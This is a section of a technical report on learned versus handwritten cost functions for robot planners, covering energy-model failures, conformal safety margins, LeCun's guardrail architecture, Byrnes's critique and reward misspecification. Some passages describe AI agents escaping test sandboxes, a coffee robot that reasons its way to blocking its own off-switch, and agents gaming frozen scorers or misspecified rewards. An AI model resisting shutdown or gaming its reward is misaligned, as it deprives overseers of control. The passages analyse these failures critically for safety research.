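In Du and colleagues' work, the learned energy was low in places the robot had never been, because contrastive training shapes the energy only at recorded states and negative samples. *Geometry over Density* (2026), a study of detecting unfamiliar images, assumes that the slope a diffusion model learns may also be arbitrary far from its training data.

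The energy can also be wrong close to the data. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) trained image energies with negative samples from 100-step Langevin runs that started from noise. The samples looked realistic after 100 steps, but in much longer runs they became oversaturated and their energy fell well below that of real images. Every earlier model of this kind that they examined had the same defect.

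Training balances the average energy of the samples against that of the recordings, but a network can reach this balance without learning the right density. If the starting noise is a distance R from the data and the sampler takes L steps, training can produce an energy slope that moves the samples about R/L per step, so they reach the data just as the run ends. Doubling L halves the slope, and the samples still don't settle. In a two-dimensional test with a known density, the short-run samples matched that density, but the learned density was far too concentrated.

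A planner that minimises such an energy can continue beyond 100 steps and move past the realistic states to stranger ones with lower energy. Nijkamp and colleagues avoided the problem by matching the sampler's noise to the narrowest direction of the data and starting each run from earlier samples. This took 500 steps per update, while starting from fresh noise would have taken about 20,000.

Lee and colleagues' much larger model shows a milder version of this effect. They trained it with 40-step runs, and its images were best after 60 steps. By 120 steps, three times the training length, the images were sharper and more typical of their class but less varied. Even 120 steps is a short test of where the lowest energies lie.

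### Plain pictures look probable

A model's likelihood can be high even when an input is unfamiliar. In the best-known example, *Do deep generative models know what they don't know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues showed that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, can give higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the best possible warning of unfamiliar inputs if those inputs are uniformly distributed. The best test compares an input's density among familiar inputs with its density among unfamiliar ones, and if the second density is the same everywhere, only the first matters. But images of house numbers are far from uniformly distributed, and what counts as uniform depends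 on the units, as explained in an earlier section.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes two explanations: the densest regions can lie away from typical samples, as in the 100-dimensional Gaussian, or the models may have estimated the density badly. Nalisnick and colleagues pointed to the lower variance of the house-number images. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ruled this out in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* by adding faint noise to the house numbers. The likelihoods of the noisy images dropped below those of the CIFAR-10 images, even though the house numbers' pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262.

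Lu and colleagues found a broader pattern within CIFAR-10 itself. Models of very different kinds gave the highest densities to smooth, uncluttered images. The density rankings had correlations of between 0.58 and 0.90 with how well each image compresses as a JPEG file. The lowest of these came from I-JEPA, an image encoder from the same family as the latent planners' encoders. (An encoder doesn't output a density, so they estimated one from how it stretches the space around each image.)

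They then trained models on a single image, the one to which models trained on the full set had assigned the lowest probability. Two of the three models still assigned higher probability to simple images they had never seen, and their rankings correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with those of the models trained on the full set. The third, PixelCNN++, assigned higher probability to images that resembled its one training example. DINOv2, the other encoder tested, didn't show the pattern on CIFAR-10 but did on larger images.

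Given these results, a low energy is weak evidence that a state is familiar. The energy may be lower when a robot faces a blank wall than when it faces the cluttered kitchen where it was trained, and a planner that minimizes energy would then turn the robot towards the wall.

### Energy as an alarm

In 2020, Liu and colleagues proposed an energy score for ordinary image classifiers. A classifier gives each class k a number zₖ, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. *TriScore* (2026) gives the score as

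E(x) = −T log Σ exp(zₖ/T)

where T is a temperature. Low energy is meant to indicate a familiar input. With T = 1, the logits (10, 8, 8) and (2, 0, 0) both give the first class a probability of 0.79, but their energies are −10.24 and −2.24. The score thus uses the overall size of the logits, which the probabilities discard.

That overall size is another arbitrary constant. Standard classifier training depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the training loss. If the score works, it is because networks tend to produce larger logits on familiar inputs, but the loss doesn't require this. A later training stage can require it by pushing familiar examples below one energy and unfamiliar examples above another. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease images, sets those two limits from its own model's energies, because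 limits from another model would be on the wrong scale. This stage also needs unfamiliar examples, and a designer can't collect every kind.

Lee and colleagues tested their image energy as an alarm without any such stage. The figures give the chance that an unfamiliar image has a higher energy than a familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Unfamiliar images | Energy model | DiT, a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
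| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.904 | 0.777 |
| Textures | 0.687 | 0.439 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.640 | 0.505 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.636 | 0.669 |
| Average | 0.717 | 0.598 |

The energy model is better on average, but a robot would need more reliable detection. If the energies in each set followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly rejected 5 per cent of familiar images would catch about 58 per cent of the iNaturalist images and only 12 per cent of those from Places365. Nobody chose these images for their low energy, whereas a planner selects states for low energy, and the novelty scores that Tian and colleagues tried on adversarial plans did little better than guessing.

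### A margin from held-out runs

Conformal prediction doesn't require the energy to be right. It measures how wrong a model was on data kept out of training, and turns those errors into a margin. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the basic version for a car that must avoid a pedestrian:

1. Record N new walks, and for each one find the largest distance between the predicted and the actual position.
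2. Sort these N errors. For a failure rate of α, take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it r.
3. Plan a path that stays at least r further from the predicted pedestrian than safety requires.

With 99 walks and α = 0.1, r is the 90th smallest error. If the next walk is like the others, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being at most r. The guarantee holds even for a bad predictor, though r will be larger. Small failure rates need a lot of data. For α = 0.001, a finite margin requires at least 999 walks.

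The same method can set a threshold on an energy. A designer collects states known to be unsafe and sets the threshold so that at most 5 per cent of them pass. But this limit is an average over all unsafe states. If 5 per cent of the falls in the collection happened in the pantry, the threshold of 3 roughly meets the target while accepting every fall there.

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, build a planner on a LeWM-style world model with three conformal margins. One surrounds each predicted state with a region meant to contain the actual state. Another sets the threshold of a learned classifier that recognises forbidden states, using labels from a rule in the simulator. The last keeps the plan inside a region that holds most of the calibration data. The table gives the share of runs that respected the safety limit:

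| Planner | Cube, with a height limit | Rope, around an obstacle | Reacher, with a joint limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Classifier | 25% | 78% | 100% |
| Classifier and familiar region | 31% | 69% | 100% |
| Classifier, familiar region and error margin | 94% | 100% | 100% |

Allowing for prediction error made a large difference, but restricting the planner to familiar states had no clear effect. On the rope task, the full method reached the goal in 89 per cent of runs and the planner without constraints in 100 per cent. Each figure comes from about 35 runs, so the planner without constraints could still have a true failure rate of up to 8 per cent.

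A threshold cannot recover information that the encoder discards. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share a representation, and when they do, a filter must accept both or reject both.

### The planner changes the data

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the joint probability of the calibration runs and the new run is the same in any order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls such guarantees "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free".

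A planner breaks this condition by searching. Suppose the model's error exceeds r on 10 per cent of plans. If the planner compares 20 plans with independent errors, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one error exceeds r, and the planner will tend to pick that plan if the error makes it look good. Nath and colleagues assume exchangeability and support the assumption by calibrating on varied, randomised runs. Their tests suggest that this was enough for the tasks they studied, but random runs don't contain the plans that a more extensive search would find.

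Adding a safety margin also changes the data. *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that a safety filter can trigger recovery actions that were absent from the calibration runs. The paper's filter adjusts to the prediction errors it observes. This improved safety in simulation and on a real robot, but the filter has no formal guarantee. A car that leaves more room may also change how pedestrians walk, so that the old margin no longer fits.

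### Changing the plan by a limited amount

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repair the guarantee by limiting how far each update can go. The car starts with a margin known to be safe, drives many times and measures a new error quantile q. Before it switches to a new plan, it enlarges q by the most that the pedestrian's path could change in response. If r is the old margin and q is smaller, the new margin is

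(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

where κ, which must be below 1, combines how strongly the pedestrian reacts to the car with how strongly the plan reacts to the margin. If r is 2 metres, q is 1 metre and κ is 0.5, the next margin is 1.33 metres instead of 1.

In the simulation, the pedestrian moved away from the car, and the predictor ignored this reaction. With the repair, the pedestrian stayed within the margin at the target rate of 90 per cent. Recalibrating without the enlargement brought the rate close to zero in early episodes, and the rate also ended up near zero with margins based on a single calibration. In a second test, with drones, all the methods avoided every collision, so the results did not show which was safer. The method needs a limit on how strongly people react, and nobody knows that limit exactly for real pedestrians.

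Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use something the agent does know, which is how its own choices have changed. They start from a safe policy π₀ and an optimised one π, and use

π_β(a) ∝ min(π(a), β π₀(a))

A small β gives the safe policy, and increasing it moves the planner towards the optimised policy. Suppose the safe policy takes three kitchen routes 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and the optimised policy takes them 30, 10 and 60 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the combined policy takes them 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the time. If the third route, the laptop route, always causes damage and the others never do, then β = 1 is the largest value a designer can use while keeping damage to at most 20 per cent of runs.

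In practice the damage rates are unknown, so the method estimates them by reweighting data from the safe policy. It raises β from its smallest value and stops before the estimated rate, with an allowance for the unseen next case, exceeds the tolerance. Picking the boldest policy that looks safe would favour policies whose risk is underestimated by chance. The proof therefore accounts for the choice of β by including an extra term for how much β would change if one data point were replaced.

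In a test on designing molecule-like sequences, more than 80 per cent of the optimised policy's proposals became infeasible without this control. With it, the rate stayed near the chosen level, and moderate limits slightly improved the best designs, probably because fewer trials were wasted. The theorem assumes exact weights, but those used in the experiments were approximate. Its guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that it may fail for the particular set a designer has. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' guarantee holds for most individual sets, but they have to aim for a higher rate than the one they guarantee. To be 95 per cent sure of a 90 per cent rate, they aim for about 94 per cent with 1,000 runs and nearly 99 per cent with 200.

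Prinster and colleagues didn't test a planner that minimises a learned energy. Their method assumes that the situations an agent faces stay the same when its policy changes, but a robot's next state depends on its last action. A designer could get around this by treating each run as one choice, as long as the starting states don't change. The method would then need the probability of every run under both the old and new policies, which is hard to compute for a planner that averages or refits hundreds of samples at each step.

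## Keeping part of the cost hand-written

The guarantees in the previous section all require someone to define harm. Nath and colleagues' safety classifier was trained on labels from a handwritten rule, and Prinster and colleagues' method requires past runs labeled by whether they caused damage. So a designer who learns most of a specification may still have to write part of it by hand, and has to decide which part.

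### A hard-wired cost and a learned critic

The best-known answer comes from Yann LeCun, whose 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* also proposed the JEPA world models described earlier. It splits the cost of a state into two sums:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The IC terms make up the intrinsic cost, which engineers write and training never changes. For a robot, they might measure excessive force, dangerous heat or a low battery. LeCun also suggests drives such as curiosity, enjoying human company and finding human pain unpleasant. He wants these terms fixed so that the agent's behaviour can't collapse or drift as it learns.

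The TC terms are the trainable critic, a network that predicts future intrinsic cost. It learns from stored episodes by comparing its prediction for an earlier state with the intrinsic cost that followed. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v for the current task. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that the configurator is the only way for people to change what the agent pursues. The 2022 paper leaves this module largely unspecified.

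Even with a hard-wired intrinsic cost, the planner depends on the critic to account for anything beyond its planning horizon. Suppose a robot plans 20 steps ahead and its battery will run out in 60. Every plan has zero intrinsic cost over those 20 steps, so only the critic's estimate can favour plans that head for the charger. That estimate is learned, so minimising it has the weaknesses described in "What harder search does to a learned score".

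In later talks LeCun gives more prominence to guardrails, which are fixed cost terms for safety. The slides of LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, apply them to the entire predicted trajectory. If G is the guardrail cost, the planner solves

minimise C_task(s_H) + Σ G(sₜ)

The latent goal cost depended only on the end of a plan. A partly hand-written cost can also penalize coffee spilled on the way, if someone has written a term for spills.

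### Guardrails at every step

LeCun defends this design on the grounds that a planner evaluates its guardrails for every output. Developers make a language model safe by fine-tuning it beforehand, and he argues that someone can always find a prompt that breaks this conditioning. In a lecture at ETH Zurich in June 2026, *World Models* (2026), he called a planner with guardrails "intrinsically safe" and said that nobody could jailbreak it: "It can do nothing but optimize the guardrail objectives and the task objective." His slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, also titled *World Models* (2026), show guardrail costs attached to each predicted state. His company, AMI Labs, also promises plans "subject to safety guardrails" in its statement *Real World. Real Intelligence*.

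LeCun has applied similar reasoning to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments. He called them "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the enclosures meant to contain the agents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). On October 12, 2026, he said in Seoul that better system architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*图灵奖得主杨立昆*, 2026).

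A planner that applies its guardrails while choosing an action has a real advantage over one that relies on behaviour learned in training. But including a guardrail in the cost doesn't guarantee that the planner will obey it. If passing close to a laptop adds 10 to the cost and the detour adds 12, a planner that minimises the sum will pass close to the laptop. LeCun sometimes makes a stronger claim. In a reply to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he writes that the system "must" abide by its guardrails. That requires a constraint, because other costs can outweigh a weighted term in a sum.

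The guardrails also apply to predicted states, so if the world model wrongly predicts that the cup stays upright, the guardrail cost is zero even though the coffee lands on the keyboard. LeCun's 2024 slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. He also told Forlini that the escaped agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them. If so, better sandboxes would have contained them, but a guardrail would still have to supply what the request left out.

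### What nobody knows how to write

The 2022 paper discusses the intrinsic cost in only a few passages. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) objects that nobody knows what to put in it. He accepts that the architecture might lead to AI that is controllable and kind, as LeCun hopes, but says this would require a cost function that we have good reason to expect would produce such AI. He argues that the paper's suggestions give reason to expect the opposite.

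Some of the proposed drives directly conflict with human control. An agent whose cost rises as its battery runs down has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it. A curious agent has a reason to secure its own supply of new experiences. Researchers call the general pattern instrumental convergence: almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent stays switched on, has resources and prevents anyone from changing the goal.

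Suppose delivering coffee is worth 10 to the kitchen robot, and there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. The ordinary plan is worth 8 on average. If blocking the switch takes time and effort worth 1, a plan that starts by blocking it is worth 9, even though the cost function has no term for the switch.

Byrnes thinks removing the troublesome drives wouldn't be enough, because the agent may need curiosity to learn anything, and an ordinary aim such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives. His argument requires only a search that finds low-cost plans and a world model good enough to predict what people will do. LeCun doesn't answer it when he dismisses fears of a robot takeover in his slides as a projection of human nature, because he argues only that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. None of the planners in this report has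 such a world model, so Byrnes's argument concerns much more capable systems, and he offers no experiment.

In his slides, LeCun suggests finding the right objectives by trial and error in sandboxed systems. He adds that people already have long experience designing objectives for powerful entities through laws. Byrnes doubts that the work can wait, because if researchers solve everything except the intrinsic cost, they will know how to build a capable agent before they know how to build one that cares about people.

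### Learning the hard-wired part

The drives meant to make the agent kind are also difficult to specify, because no sensor measures a nearby human's joy the way one measures battery level. Byrnes sketches one possible way to build such a term. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether a nearby human is experiencing joy, is praising the robot or is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, in which pain counts negatively. The engineers then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

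Freezing the cost stops the agent from altering it but doesn't make it correct. Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people into beds and gives them endless heroin so that they praise it in their delirium. Frames showing this might get the highest score on every question. In a milder example, an agent edits films of happy people and discovers that certain textures push the score abnormally high.

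Earlier sections described these failures of learned scorers. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to predict that network's output for plans unlike any the agent has tried. In both cases the search favours whatever the networks score too highly. The drawer that Bakshi and Bose's planner never opened is a small example.

One reader of Byrnes's post suggested training the scorer mainly on unlabelled data, to predict what a typical person would feel. Byrnes replied that such pretraining is already good practice for any scorer of this kind and does not solve the hard problem. Another reader pointed out that the cost module would receive the world model's representation instead of raw video. That might help the scorer generalise, but people would then have to rate lists of numbers that partly reflect how the agent is thinking about a scene. The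 meaning of those numbers would also change as the world model kept learning, while the cost stayed frozen. A commenter suggested updating the world model slowly as well, only between versions, so that the cost and its human overseers could keep up.

LeCun doesn't rule out learning the cost. His 2024 slides list "Learning Cost Modules" by inverse reinforcement learning among the problems to solve. The learned energy would be low for observed trajectories, so the question of which common behaviours are wanted would return.

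### Reading the plan before it runs

A planner predicts a sequence of states before acting, whether its cost is learned or handwritten, so somebody could examine those states and reject any plan that leads to a catastrophe. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that these predictions make a planner much easier to interpret than a system that maps observations straight to actions. Each action also has a clear reason, which is the low-cost state the planner predicted it would bring about.

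Commenters were less confident. The predicted states are still long lists of numbers from a trained network, and Byrnes thought reading them might be extraordinarily hard, though even harder in other designs. According to the post itself, the modules may also not stay separate. If engineers train them together, the world model or the configurator could take over part of the decision-making, and someone inspecting the system would then look for it in the wrong place.

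The small world models in earlier sections provide some evidence both for and against relying on inspection. Singh could read the agent's position from LeWM's representation, so in a simple world the plan is readable. But nearly all the adversarial plans that Tian and colleagues found on Cube had predicted endings that looked ordinary, so an inspector would have seen a plausible plan. Inspection can catch a plan whose predicted consequences are bad, but it helps much less when the prediction is wrong.

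### Handwritten rewards fail too

Handwriting the entire cost has risks too. In their 2022 paper *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on plausible but slightly wrong handwritten rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and a video game. They varied the agents' ability by changing network size, training time, how finely the agents could control their actions, and how accurate their observations were. More capable agents often earned more of the handwritten reward but less of the true reward.

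In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. It was meant to keep journeys short, but its reward was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge smoothly, but networks past a certain size blocked the slip road so that the motorway traffic never had to slow down. Blocking can raise the average speed even though the waiting car never finishes its journey. To take invented numbers, if 19 cars travel at 30 metres per second while one waits, the average is 28.5, whereas letting it in might slow all twenty to 25.

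The change was sudden, which makes such failures hard to foresee from tests on weaker agents. A person comparing two recordings would probably have noticed the error at once, so a reward learned from comparisons might have avoided it.

Experts make such mistakes on tasks they know well. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines rewards that researchers had published for self-driving cars. In one check, it calculates how often a car could crash before the reward favours leaving it parked. A reward of 1 per kilometre and −10 per crash, for instance, favours driving as long as the car covers more than ten kilometres between crashes. The rewards it could check this way favoured driving even if the car crashed far more often than a drunk teenage driver does. It seems that nobody had checked for this flaw before, although a reader can find it in a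 handwritten reward with simple arithmetic, which isn't possible with a network.

The same mathematics covers handwritten and learned rewards. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan treat any stated reward as a stand-in that tracks the true reward under an ordinary reference policy but may stop doing so under optimisation. They tested handwritten rewards for traffic, epidemics and blood sugar, and a learned reward for a language model. In each case they penalise the χ² divergence between the distributions of states and actions that the new and reference policies visit. Bakshi and Bose's planner uses a χ² limit for a similar reason.

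Handwritten and learned costs tend to be wrong in different ways. A handwritten cost is usually wrong about a few things its writer left out, and these errors are the same everywhere. It also applies where there is no recorded data, so the rule against leaving the track still holds on a track the car has never driven. A learned cost can capture preferences that nobody could put into words, but its errors are scattered and tend to grow with distance from the training data. A handwritten rule can only use quantities that the robot can measure. "Keep half a metre from any laptop" is easy to write, but a robot with a camera needs a learned detector to apply it.

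### Driving by rules

Driving provides the best-measured comparison. The nuPlan benchmark replays recorded traffic scenes in simulation and scores a planner from 0 to 100 on collisions, progress, comfort and similar criteria. It separately scores how closely the planned path matches the human driver's.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues won the 2023 nuPlan competition, and described their planners in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. The rule-based one, PDM-Closed, follows the centre of the lane. It combines five target speeds with three sideways offsets to get 15 proposals, simulates each for four seconds on the assumption that other road users keep their current speed and direction, and executes the best. If that one is about to cause a collision, the car brakes hard. The score has the form

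score = (product of pass marks) × (weighted average of the rest)

The pass marks cover at-fault collisions, leaving the road and driving the wrong way. A zero on any of them makes the whole score zero, so progress cannot make up for an at-fault collision. The weighted average covers progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision.

| Planner, 2023 | Match to the human path | Driving score, with traffic that reacts |
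|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, learned by imitation | 86 | 54 |
| PlanCNN, learned by imitation | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed, rules | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, rules with a learned correction | 84 | 92 |

The planner that best predicted human driving drove poorly, while the paths of the top-performing planner had little in common with the human ones. In PDM-Hybrid, the learned part adjusts only the section of the path more than two seconds ahead. This doubled the match to the human path but did not improve the driving, because the car replans long before it reaches that section.

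The comparison gives the rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, an important advantage. It picks proposals using a score modelled on the benchmark's own, so its specification was nearly identical to the one used to grade it, while the imitation planners had to infer good driving from recordings. The result shows how well a simple planner does when its handwritten cost function is right, but not how often such a function would be right on a real road.

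Learned planners have since caught up on the standard test. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents Diffusion Planner, which learns from human trajectories. The "hard" columns use a smaller set of difficult scenes. In the replayed columns, other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does.

| Planner | Standard, replayed | Standard, reacting | Hard, replayed | Hard, reacting |
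|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 92 | 65 | 75 |
| Diffusion Planner | 90 | 83 | 76 | 69 |
| Diffusion Planner with handwritten scoring | 94 | 93 | 79 | 82 |
| Recorded human driving | 94 | 80 | 86 | 69 |

The planner in the third row uses a handwritten score to choose among variations of the learned trajectory. It has the best result of the three planners in every column. The improvement is largest when the traffic reacts, at 10 points on the standard scenes and 13 on the hard ones.

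The hard scenes overstate the weakness of the rules, however. Cheng, Chen and colleagues built the set for *Rethinking Imitation-based Planners for Autonomous Driving* (2023) by running PDM-Closed on many scenes and keeping those where it scored worst. Any planner would look bad on a test chosen that way. Still, PDM-Closed can't drive round a car parked across its lane, because it never strays more than a metre from the lane's centre. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) tested planners on rare situations of this kind, and neither the rule-based nor the learned ones could handle them safely.

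A better cost function wouldn't fix that failure, because the proposals never include the manoeuvre that the situation requires. A designer could keep the handwritten score and learn the proposals, which is roughly the approach in the third row.

CaRL, a 2025 system by Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, divides the work similarly. It learns a driving policy by reinforcement learning from 500 million simulated steps, but its reward is handwritten and very short. The car earns credit for the share of its route that it completes, and breaking a rule either reduces the credit or ends the episode. CaRL scored 91 on the standard scenes in both modes, higher than the imitation planners. More elaborate rewards, which summed terms for position, direction and progress, did worse as training grew. So in these comparisons, people still defined good driving for the strongest learned drivers.

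### Constraints around a learned energy

A designer who wants a learned energy and a rule that it can't override can make the rule a constraint:

minimise E(τ) subject to g(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step

Here g might be half a metre minus the distance to the nearest laptop. Unlike a guardrail cost, this constraint can't be outweighed by a reduction in energy. This matters especially with learned energies, which have no natural units and may have no lower limit, so a designer can't know in advance whether a penalty of 10 or 10,000 will be enough.

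In the kitchen example, the model underrated the danger of the laptop route, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised the true average cost from 3.47 to 4.97. If a constraint excludes that route, the planner chooses only between the other two, whose energies are correct. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 then reduces the true average cost from 1.24 to 1.00. If the model had also underrated the danger to a toddler on the floor, the laptop constraint would not have corrected that error.

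Hard limits can make the search more difficult. If every proposal breaks the rule, as nearly happened after hard bumps on Williams and colleagues' dirt track, a planner that discards violations has no proposals left and needs a fallback, such as PDM-Closed's emergency brake. Diffusion planners have a related difficulty. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) corrects the trajectory at each denoising step so that it respects the constraint, but parts of the path can then get stuck against the edge of an obstacle. Two of the paper's variants avoid this by loosening the constraint in the early steps and tightening it later.

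Predictions can also be wrong even when the constraint is right, which is why Nath and colleagues' safety classifier worked much better on Cube once the planner allowed for prediction error. Urain and colleagues' planner took a softer approach, using the learned energy to guide the early search and the handwritten costs to determine the final result.

### A stated cost as evidence

All these hybrids use the handwritten part of the cost exactly as written. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced in a 2017 paper of that name, treats it as evidence about what the designer meant. The method assumes that designers write a cost with particular environments in mind and check that it works there, so the cost gives little evidence of what they would want in situations those environments didn't contain.

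Let ĉ be the stated cost and c the intended one. The method assumes that designers tend to write costs that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(ĉ | c) = exp(−β c(τ_ĉ)) / Σ exp(−β c(τ_c′))

Here τ_ĉ is the trajectory the stated cost produces there, the sum covers every cost c′ the designer could have written, and β measures how careful the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended cost.

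Suppose the coffee robot's designer wrote a cost of 1 per metre travelled for a training kitchen without laptops. The prior probability is 0.9 that the designer cares only about distance, and 0.1 that the designer also wants a penalty of 20 for passing close to a laptop but didn't think to include it. Both costs lead to the same route in the training kitchen, so the stated cost is equally likely under either hypothesis and the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1.

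The robot then moves to a kitchen where the short route passes a laptop:

| Route | Only distance matters | Laptops matter too | Average cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the laptop, 5 metres | 5 | 25 | 7 | 25 |
| Round the table, 8 metres | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A robot that takes the stated cost literally goes past the laptop. So does one that minimises the average cost, because it would avoid the laptop only if the second hypothesis had a probability above 15 per cent. A robot that plans for the worst case walks three extra metres. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this worst-case rule. In their main test, the designer's maps contained grass and dirt, and the robot's new map also contained lava. Their planner went round the lava, although nobody had told it that lava was bad.

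If the training kitchen had contained the same laptop, the stated cost would have been evidence about whether laptops matter. It would have sent the robot past the laptop, and a designer who cared about laptops would probably have noticed and added the penalty. With β = 0.1 and those two costs to choose from, the designer writes the distance-only cost with probability 0.57 if only distance matters and 0.15 if laptops matter too. Observing the distance-only cost therefore lowers the probability that laptops matter from 10 per cent to 2.9 per cent.

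When there are many possible costs, the planner draws a sample of them and takes the worst case within it, so the robot's caution depends partly on the sample size. If the laptop penalty has a probability of 10 per cent, it appears in 65 per cent of samples of ten and more than 99 per cent of samples of fifty. If its probability is 2.9 per cent, the figures are about 25 and 77 per cent. A large sample therefore makes the robot avoid things that the designer almost certainly didn't mind.

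Comparing worst cases also requires measuring costs under both hypotheses from the same zero. Adding 100 to every cost under the first hypothesis doesn't change what that designer wants, but it makes the worst cases 105 for the laptop route and 108 for the route round the table, so the robot goes past the laptop. Measuring each cost relative to a reference route fixes this. If the reference is the route round the table, that route scores 0 under both hypotheses, and the laptop route scores −3 under the first and +17 under the second, whatever constant is added to all the costs under either hypothesis.

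Bakshi and Bose's cautious ensemble also avoids plans on which its members disagree, but those members share many of their errors, whereas the hypotheses in inverse reward design differ on exactly the points that the stated cost leaves open. However, somebody has to list what might matter. A robot whose hypotheses leave out laptops will take no extra care around one, and a robot that treats every unfamiliar object as a possible hazard may be too cautious to do its job. Byrnes has the same worry about penalising an AI for straying from familiar situations. He sees the beginnings of a promising approach, but expects the obvious versions to cripple the AI's ability to learn anything new.
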